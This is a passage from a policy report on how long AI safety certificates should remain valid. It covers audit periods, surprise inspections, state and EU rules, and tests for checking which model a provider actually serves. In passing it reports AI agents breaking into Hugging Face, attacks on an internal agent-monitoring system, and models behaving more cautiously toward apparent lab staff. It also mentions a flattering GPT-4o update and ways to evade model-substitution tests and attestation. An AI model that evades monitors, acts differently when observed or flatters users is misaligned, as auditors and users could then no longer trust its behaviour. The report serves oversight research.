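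The cheapest period from the formula is short compared with these audit lengths. If a second-level audit takes three months and the certificate lasts 4.9, the next audit has to start less than two months after the last one ended. First-level audits are cheaper, so the formula (with L and r unchanged) gives a shorter period of 2.4 to 3.6 months, but an audit at that level can also take a few months. In both cases, the assessor would be on site for much of the year.

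Actual engagements have been shorter and narrower. Charnock and colleagues describe two in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside a developer's offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned two days on site and needed six. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither engagement tried to support a certificate, which would have to cover far more.

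Shorter certificates also require more assessment staff. Suppose five developers each had one product on a 4.9-month certificate, and each assessment took one team three months. That would mean about 12 assessments a year, enough to occupy three teams year-round. Yearly certificates would need a little over one team, and three-year certificates less than half of one.

Each of the three teams needs rare skills. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Many people with that expertise hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar people from leading an audit of a company whose shares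 they hold, but would let them take part if they disclose the holding, since excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Krywko also reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, so two audits might examine quite different things.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for the parts of a company that change more slowly, such as governance, safety culture, security and incident response. They leave releases and day-to-day model behaviour to event-triggered reviews and automated monitoring. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluators stay inside frontier developers permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap where evaluators lack the capacity for a permanent presence.

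The formula gives their recommendation some support. With the same inputs, the best fixed period costs $5.6 million a year, of which $3.2 million is loss from inaccurate certificates. A permanent team that noticed every change at once and kept its conclusions current may well cost less, at "several million dollars" a year. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, calls desks and badges for auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo thinks that auditors who make friends with the staff will find it hard to criticise the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings.

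### Known dates and surprise visits

The analysis so far assumes that the developer behaves the same way whatever the schedule. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose effort can depend on the schedule. The firm's product is of either high or low quality. Quality changes at random moments, and the firm's effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the current quality to everyone, and wants a schedule that keeps the firm working at full effort.

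If inspection dates are known, a firm has little reason to try just after an inspection and good reason to make a show of effort just before the next, which is called "window dressing". The cheapest way to keep the firm working is therefore to inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. But if the regulator mainly wants information, random visits are wasteful, because some come soon after the last one, when it already has a good idea of the quality. Such a regulator should wait until its uncertainty has grown and then inspect on a fixed date.

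When both matter, the best schedule combines the two. After each inspection, a firm is guaranteed a fixed period without another. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others into a pool from which it draws at random. A certificate could work similarly, with a few months free of inspections followed by unannounced spot checks.

The cost formula above covers only the information side, because it assumes that the schedule doesn't affect when changes happen. For an AI product, that assumption is fairly reasonable when the assessor is measuring what a fixed model can do, which a company would find hard to improve in the week before a visit. It is a poor assumption for record-keeping, monitoring team staffing or how quickly people respond to alerts. Charnock and colleagues similarly expect surprise visits to add little where the company could not easily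 have prepared the evidence.

In Varas and colleagues' model, the firm cares about inspections only because they affect its reputation. They expect that fines or other direct payments would move the best schedule towards fixed dates, because the firm would then have other reasons to behave. A certificate that buyers insist on might have the same effect. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) also favour fixed dates in *Relational enforcement*, where the regulator wants firms both to comply and to report their own failures. In their model, inspections run in regular cycles, which stop while a failure the firm has reported remains unresolved. Their model is probably closer to AI certification than one without reporting, since an assessor depends on the developer to disclose changes between visits.

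*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) shows how people exploit a known schedule. It reports a field experiment on vendors selling hake in breach of a regulation. The researchers varied how often inspectors came and whether the timing was predictable, and used mystery shoppers to observe the vendors. Vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other combination. In markets with a predictable schedule, freezing the fish, another way around the rules, also became more common in the second half of the month, rising from 7.2% to 10%.

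Frequent, predictable visits gave fish vendors the most chances to learn the pattern, so a shorter fixed period for AI certificates may encourage evasion even as it catches more changes. Unlike the vendors, AI developers don't need to learn the pattern, because the expiry date is printed on the certificate.

Surprise visits are common in other fields. Charnock and colleagues mention nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and restaurant hygiene in the UK. Such visits would be harder to arrange at an AI developer, which may need to vet the visitors, give them secure laptops, and find staff to supervise them and answer questions. A visit might also force the company to pause a large training run. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer knows the period when a review may come, but not the day.

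Surprise audits also catch only the company off guard. Krywko reports an experiment by the AI research group Transluce in which frontier models changed their behaviour according to who they seemed to be talking to, and tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an unannounced auditor who identifies herself in the test prompts may still not see what ordinary users see.

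### Yearly audits in Illinois, and no fixed term in California or New York

Illinois will soon impose the shortest fixed interval for outside scrutiny of frontier developers in the United States. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

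The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, and assesses its internal controls. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit produces a report rather than a certificate, so nothing expires, and each report gets older until the next one replaces it. The engrossed text requires the developer to retain an auditor annually but sets no maximum gap between reports, so two reports could in principle be much more than 12 months apart, as with the surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001.

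A yearly audit is defensible because it mostly covers procedures. If procedures change materially once every two years, as guessed earlier, a yearly audit of them is accurate 79% of the time. Models change faster, and the bill covers them separately by requiring a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the bill doesn't require developers to involve them. A model could therefore come out in February and be replaced by June without an independent auditor looking at the developer until the following January.

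Illinois also requires developers to review their risk frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the laws of the three states that regulate frontier AI and finds that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. New York's RAISE Act therefore has no audit interval to compare.

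California has since added a voluntary route. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* announces that SB 813 will take effect on 1 January and set up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the bill's June 2026 version, lists no term for a positive assessment and no renewal date. Under that version, a commission would write the standards and consider, among other criteria, whether a system should face ongoing monitoring or periodic reassessment. It would have to review the standards at least once a year.

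That division makes some sense. A legislature that wrote "12 months" into law would have trouble changing the number if model releases sped up, while a body that revises its standards every year could shorten the period as evidence came in. But the body could also leave the question unanswered for years, and a verification organisation competing for clients has little reason to offer the shortest term on the market.

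### Web certificates: from 398 days to 47

Web security is the clearest example of an industry shortening the life of its own certificates. A TLS certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real owner of a web address and encrypt the connection. Certificate authorities issue these files and agree on the rules with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum (2025), which voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47.

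According to Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on managing these certificates, the maximum term fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. A certificate issued before each date keeps its original term, so one issued for 398 days on 14 March 2026 remains valid until mid-April 2027. A shorter term for AI certificates would presumably take effect just as slowly, with three-year certificates issued under the old rules still in force years later.

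Encryption Consulting reports that Apple proposed the change and that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. The official count in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) shows that 25 of the 30 issuers voted in favour and none voted against, even though their customers would have to renew about eight times as often.

The main reason was to limit exposure time. If a thief steals the secret key behind a certificate, or an issuer grants one to the wrong person, browsers may go on trusting it until it expires. A shorter life limits the damage even when nobody has noticed the problem. A fixed date has the same advantage for unreported changes to an AI system. DigiCert, one of the issuers that voted yes, also cites "cryptographic agility", meaning that the whole web can move to a new encryption method sooner when old certificates expire sooner.

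Domain names that change hands were another reason for shortening certificate lifetimes. Before it issues a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. Under the old rules, it could reuse that check for 398 days. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* explains that the previous owner's certificates stay valid after a sale. In the worst case, an authority could issue a certificate 398 days after checking the domain, and a former owner could hold a valid certificate until 796 days after the check. The new rules eventually limit reuse to 10 days and certificates to 47 days, which reduces the worst case to 57 days. AppViewX says that forum members debated the reuse limit more intensely than the 47-day limit.

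By the time an AI certificate expires, its oldest evidence can be as old as the validity period plus the time the issuer allows between collecting evidence and issuing the certificate. A rule that capped the validity period at one year but let assessors reuse test results up to a year old would allow two-year-old evidence, which in AI would usually be about a retired model.

Web certificates can have such short lifetimes because a server can automatically prove control of a domain and fetch a new certificate, at almost no cost. Automation can fail, and Encryption Consulting warns of renewed certificates that a company obtains but never installs. Still, c is close to zero, so the formula gives a very short T.

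With L = $10 million and r = 2, the formula makes a 47-day period the cheapest choice for AI certificates only if one assessment costs about $140,000. That is less than half the lowest figure Brundage and colleagues give for their lightest audit. An audit lasting "a few weeks" would also take up much of the 47 days.

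## Certificates tied to a model version

Under a version rule, an assessor names the exact version examined, and the certificate lapses when the developer changes that version. Nobody has to guess how long the product will stay the same. A product built on GPT-5 would lose its certificate on the day its maker moved it to GPT-5.1. If the product never changed, it would keep its certificate, and its maker would not have to pay for another assessment.

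A system can also get worse without a version change. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company that used a machine-learning model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. A version rule would have left that model's certificate in force, so the rule needs to be combined with monitoring or an expiry date. The rule also needs a definition of "version", which is hard to write for a commercial AI product.

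### What belongs to a version

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weight files can compute a hash, a short string that changes if any number in the files changes, so two people can check that they have the same weights. A certificate that named only the weights would be easy to administer, but it would leave out much of what determines how the product behaves.

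*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) shows how much a prompt can affect a model's decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide 68 cases under invented rules for certifying spacecraft, with nested exceptions (A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B). With a plain prompt, it got 61 right, or 90%. When the prompt told it to evaluate each exemption independently, its score fell to 65%. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful acceptances rose from zero to 20. A company could make that edit in an afternoon without changing the hash of the weights.

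*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sorts changes by whether they happen in the model, the system around it, the safeguards, or the human arrangements for oversight. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in how strictly regulators treat updates, but the sorting is still useful. The table breaks the technical layers down further.

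| Part | Example of a change | What the certificate would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on new data | Hash of the weight files |
| System prompt (standing instructions given to the model) | One rewritten instruction | The text, or its hash |
| Safety filters | A higher threshold for blocking a request | Filter version and thresholds |
| Tools and data sources | Access to a web browser | Each tool, its version and its permissions |
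| Reasoning budget (how much the model may work through before it answers) | A lower default | The setting and any limit |
| Routing | Some requests go to another model | The routing rule and every model it can choose |
| Serving software and hardware | Less precise arithmetic, to save money | Software build and numerical precision |

Routing is probably the hardest of these to certify. Iacono cites an Anthropic report that requests triggering Claude Fable 5's safeguards could go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A certificate for "Fable 5" would then be ambiguous about the requests that matter most for safety. An assessor who put dangerous questions to the product would partly be testing Opus 4.8, while testing Fable 5 with the safeguards off would show answers that ordinary customers may never get.

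Anthropic could also change the product's behaviour without modifying Fable 5. If it made the safeguard more sensitive, Opus 4.8 would answer more requests. If it replaced Opus 4.8 with another model, the answers to the riskiest requests would change, but a hash of Fable 5's weights would stay the same. The certificate would have to cover both models and the rule that chooses between them.

Routing can also change by accident. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described a fault that had sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic had not released a new version, so a certificate that relied on version numbers would have remained valid.

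### Unannounced changes behind a fixed name

Many customers reach a model through an alias, a name that the provider can switch from one snapshot (a fixed, dated version) to another. Simpson and colleagues ran their tests in March 2026 and again in April, using the same aliases. Opus 4.6's errors on the 68 spacecraft cases fell from seven (10%) to one (1.5%). GPT-5.4's accuracy on 58 cases about construction insurance rose from 96.6% to 100%. Neither provider had announced a new version.

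The Opus result is hard to explain by chance. In March, Simpson and colleagues repeated the seven failed cases ten times each and got no correct answers in 70 attempts, which puts the chance of success per attempt below about 4% with 95% confidence. A model with a 4% chance on each case would get six or more of the seven right less than once in a million tries. The GPT-5.4 result is much weaker evidence because it rests on only two cases, and two answers equally likely to improve or worsen would both improve a quarter of the time.

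Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a rule-based alternative to using language models for such decisions, so they have a commercial reason to stress instability. They also withdrew an earlier finding about the effect of reasoning effort on one of the insurance tests after it failed to replicate. They can't tell from their data which layer changed, because new weights, a different default setting or a repaired server fault could each produce the same improvement.

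Both changes were improvements, but a strict rule would still have ended the certificate. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model in ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Customers saw the same name, GPT-4o, throughout.

Two customers may also be using different models under the same name at the same time. Schnurr notes that providers commonly send randomly selected users to an updated model to compare it with the current one. A certificate for the named product would then hold for only some customers.

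### When a change makes an AI system new in EU law

The AI Act's term for a change that ends the earlier assessment is "substantial modification". As Schnurr sets out, the test applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, does it affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness?
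3. Does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider or notified body assessed the system?

If an unplanned change meets either the second or the third condition, the system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. This applies "regardless of whether the modified system is intended to be further distributed" or stays with its current user, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

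The new assessment may only need to be partial. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which does not require repeating tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

Under point 4.7 of the European Commission's *Annex 7*, a provider must tell the notified body that issued its certificate about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or can be covered by a supplement to the existing certificate. Since a supplement doesn't outlast the certificate, a provider can't extend the term through a series of small updates. Like other reviews triggered by events, this one depends on the provider to report the change.

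The threshold is worded inconsistently. The Act's definition covers changes that affect compliance, while *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, covers changes that "may" affect it and gives a change of operating system as an example. Read literally, the recital would mean that much ordinary maintenance creates a new AI system. The Blue Guide is more lenient and allows software updates to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Its test also includes a new hazard or a higher risk, whereas Schnurr reads the Act's definition as covering changes that either raise or lower risk, so an update that makes a system safer could still meet the threshold.

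Schnurr gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants, whose accuracy changes significantly when its vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether this counts as a substantial change depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own tools, so the vendor would be the first to judge. A notified body would face the same question with a biometric system.

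Whether a provider needs a new assessment therefore depends largely on how broad it makes the first one, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A provider that describes many possible changes will rarely need another assessment, but a broad description is harder to test. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

The Act's transitional rule gives some providers a reason not to change their systems' design. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A provider who launches a recruitment tool for private employers in November 2027 and then leaves its design alone could therefore stay outside the high-risk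 regime.

### Changes fixed in advance under Article 43(4)

Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to the system and its performance if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

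The exception fits few frontier products, because developers normally release new versions and keep the weights fixed between releases. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed in 2022 also said most AI systems could not yet learn continuously. A company that expects to change its model next spring would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition. The company can't describe a model that does not exist yet, but it could specify the tests that any successor must pass. Schnurr leaves open whether such a plan would be enough.

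Even a planned change to one AI system can make another perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second, from another vendor, uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its plan allowed. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although it has not changed. Under a version rule, the first vendor's certificate would lapse, but the alarm system's would not.

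### New versions of general-purpose models

The Commission draws a much wider boundary for the general-purpose models underneath such products. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first main stage of training. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Two releases with different names and quite different abilities can therefore be one model in EU law if they share a pre-training run. Another company that modifies the model can become a provider itself if it uses enough computing power.

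This makes sense for duties such as keeping documentation up to date, because a provider cannot escape them by renaming a model. But it would be a poor unit for a certificate about behaviour, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests or to use tools in the training that follows pre-training.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower trigger. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers several matters, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.

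SB 53 requires each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so two developers could make the same update and only one would have to report it. Outsiders can at least compare the published criteria, and a developer that ignores its own criteria will find that awkward to defend.

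| Rule | What counts as new | Who decides first | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Provider, then any notified body that issued a certificate | New assessment, or a supplement |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | New large pre-training run | Provider | A separate model with its own duties |
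| SB 53, frontier models | New model or "substantially modified" version | Developer, by its own published criteria | New transparency report |

### Approving changes before they happen: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for future changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

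A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications, such as retraining an image classifier to work with another make of scanner. The second is a protocol that specifies which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which performance tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. The third is an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

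The manufacturer then has to follow the plan. If a retrained model fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes that the plan doesn't describe generally fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new application for significant changes. The device must also keep its intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, so a promise to "improve the model" would be too vague.

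Many US devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law requires the maker to compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. This stops a chain of planned changes from lowering the standard for later devices.

A company that builds a narrow product on another company's frontier model could copy most of this. It could choose a fixed set of test cases, set a pass mark for each, and promise to switch to a new model only after that model passes. Unlike the maker of a scanner classifier, which trains its own model, it could not describe how OpenAI or Anthropic will train the new one. The approach is even weaker for a general assistant, because no set of tests covers everything people will ask it to do.

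### Minor and major changes: Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, and its certificates apply to a named product version. Since software makers release patches all the time, the countries that recognise each other's certificates agreed on a procedure called assurance continuity:

1. The developer writes an impact analysis report, listing every change since the certified version and its effect on security.
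2. The certification body reviews the report and classes the changes as minor or major.
3. If they are minor, the body publishes a maintenance addendum, which extends the certificate to the new version.
4. If they are major, an evaluation laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results where they still apply.

The certification body decides whether the developer's analysis is right, which makes this arrangement stronger than SB 53's. The developer must compare each change with the certified version, so when it reports a tenth small change, it has to account for all ten together.

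During maintenance, the certification body checks how changes affected the product, but not whether attackers have learned new methods since the evaluation. A product could therefore receive an addendum this year based on attack tests from three years ago. Frontier models constantly face new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so an AI version of the procedure would need to repeat at least the attack tests with current methods, whether or not the model had changed.

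Changes to a model are also harder to label minor or major than changes to a firewall, where an engineer can often trace which functions a changed line of code affects. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that assessors struggle to predict whether new training data will change a system slightly or substantially, and that some changes they expect to be important turn out not to be. An assessor would have to test a retrained model to classify the change.

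### Checking that the served model is the certified one

A customer who sends requests to a provider's servers sees only the answers. Evidence that the provider has changed the model must come from the answers, a signature, or the hardware.

The same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so telling whether two sets of answers come from the same model takes a statistical test. In their 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin sampled answers to the same prompts from a service and from a reference copy of the model. Their test checks whether answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of alterations, such as running the model at lower numerical precision, with a median detection rate of 77%. They also tested 31 services offering four of Meta's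 Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

Those error rates are workable for a spot check but less suited to constant monitoring. An assessor who ran a test every day at the usual 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Requiring two independent tests to agree would cut that to about one a year, but would also lower the chance of catching a real change on a given day from 77% to 60%.

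A more sensitive method uses log probabilities, numbers that some providers release to show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token (a word or part of one). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a 2025 paper by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the average log probabilities over time. It could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where the provider discloses log probabilities, and it may be too sensitive for deciding when a certificate lapses, since a certificate that lapsed after one training step would almost never be in force.

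Providers could also evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods relying only on text were weak against subtle or adaptive substitution, such as when a provider swaps the model for a random share of requests. A test of Fable 5 with harmless prompts would not have reached Opus 4.8.

A developer can cryptographically sign its weight files so that anyone who downloads them can check that they came from that developer and that nobody has altered them. This works well for models people run themselves, but for a hosted model, the signature is no evidence that the server loaded the signed files.

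Attestation is meant to close that gap. A chip in the server measures the software as it loads and signs a report with a key stored in the hardware. If the software also checks the hash of the weights, a customer can compare the report with the values on the certificate. A router or filter on another machine would need its own report. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the keys used to sign such reports by tapping a server's memory connection with inexpensive equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company under test has.

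### Small updates, safety fixes and drift

If a certificate covers only one version of a model, each new version needs a new audit. Anthropic replaced its Opus models about every 74 days on average, and a moderately thorough audit takes months, so a product that always used the latest Opus model would be uncertified most of the time. If "version" also covers prompts and filters, correcting a typo in a prompt could invalidate the certificate.

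The strict rule's effect on safety fixes is more serious. Suppose a provider learns that a new jailbreak gets past its filter and can block it within a day. Under the strict rule, it must choose between an uncertified product with the fix and a certified product without it. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said the risk of undesirable changes was a main reason organisations typically don't retrain working systems, and having to pay for reassessment would add to that reluctance. The interviews date from 2022, and frontier developers update far more readily, but a bank or hospital using their models may well still be reluctant.

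A loose rule lets small changes add up. For example, OpenAI said its flattering GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together they might have tipped the model into flattery. A separate review of each change could have passed them all.

Testing can also miss gradual decline. Suppose a certified system gets 95% of cases right and each monthly update lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point. If the provider compares each version with the one before, using 1,000 fresh test cases each time, each update has only about a 7% chance of showing a statistically significant decline (at the 5% level), compared with 2.5% for an update that leaves accuracy unchanged. After a year, accuracy is down to 89% and errors have more than doubled. If the provider instead compares each version with the certified one, it has roughly a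 four in five chance of detecting the decline by the sixth update and will almost certainly detect it by the twelfth.

This supports a cumulative limit, which would allow updates without review until the system differed from the certified version by a set amount. Common Criteria's impact report and the FDA's comparison with the originally authorised device both use the original as the baseline. The AI Act's wording allows such a limit, since it judges whether a change is substantial against the initial conformity assessment, but it sets no numerical limit.

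Safety fixes need separate treatment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security in products with digital elements, has almost the same definition of substantial modification. Schnurr reports that under the Commission's draft guidance on the act, the test is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by opening new ways to attack the product. A stricter jailbreak filter usually would not introduce such risks. It could still do harm, for example by blocking legitimate medical questions, so a sensible rule would let the provider ship the fix at once and require tests of the side effects within a few weeks.

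Somebody also has to check that the provider labels its changes honestly. Jacobs and colleagues note that surveillance of the biometric systems that go through a notified body includes extra tests of the AI system itself, which might reveal that an update labelled "minor" was not minor. The Act's self-assessment procedure has no equivalent surveillance.

A cumulative limit also works only for behavior that someone measures. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery when it shipped the April 2025 update, so a limit based on those checks would have missed the problem. Requiring a review after a set number of updates, whatever the scores, would catch some of these cases, though many of the extra reviews would find nothing wrong.

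## Certificates tied to computing power

A limit on accumulated change needs a unit of measurement, and one that applies to any model is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. A certificate tied to compute might stay valid until the developer trained a successor with four times as much. No certification scheme seems to do this, but AI companies have used multiples of compute to decide when to repeat their own safety tests.

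Laws instead set a fixed amount of compute, and the developer of any model above it takes on extra duties. A certificate's validity depends on the multiple, which determines when someone should look at a model again.

### Fixed thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26. A model crosses such a threshold once, during training, so the threshold gives no reason to examine the model again, however much the product around it changes.

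Better training methods also make it possible to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 7 × 10^25 next year. California's rules for frontier models would then cover the first model but not an equally capable one trained a year later.

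Some critics object that thresholds cover too many developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed US federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models and could burden smaller developers. If his figure is right, the EU's presumption also starts at about 1% of the computing power used for leading models.

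### Effective compute in company safety frameworks

Companies that set multiples used effective compute, which multiplies the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, because counting only operations would miss better algorithms. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that uses three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold.

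Anthropic once tied its testing schedule partly to computing power. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since its last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out a new one if either had happened. The post objected that "routinely" set no date for the check itself, and that a plain promise to reassess at least every six months would have been better.

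OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

None of the three companies' current frameworks appears to use a multiple this way:

- **Anthropic** (version 3.4, July 2026) publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
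- **Google** (version 3.1, April 2026) assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the earlier safety justification. Size is one of the things Google considers, along with the model's origins, the types of input it handles and its benchmark results.
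- **OpenAI** has two frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that California and the EU regulate, so legal compute thresholds decide which models it applies to. The company's own Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, so its terms may change.

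Outsiders often find it hard to judge such revisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Without a change log, they note, an observer can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Anthropic keeps one, and its decision to drop the multiple may have made little difference, because a fourfold increase and a six-month limit are nearly equivalent.

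### The interval that a multiple implies

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it is g^t times its starting value after t years. A trigger set at a multiple k is reached when g^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, as in Anthropic's example, the combined yearly growth factor g is 15. Growth then reaches a fourfold trigger after ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, g would be 30 and the interval would be about five months.

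The fivefold rate describes the largest runs, and the largest models are often not the best. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. The table gives the interval in months for each multiple, and each column heading gives the growth rates for compute and algorithms.

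| Trigger (effective compute) | Compute 1.55×, algorithms 3× | Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 5×, algorithms 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 4× | 10.8 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 6× | 14.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

Someone who set a fourfold trigger expecting a review every six months could therefore wait nearly eleven months. A trigger based on raw compute alone would take even longer, because compute growing 1.55-fold a year takes 38 months to quadruple. No model in the earlier table of lifetimes stayed on sale that long.

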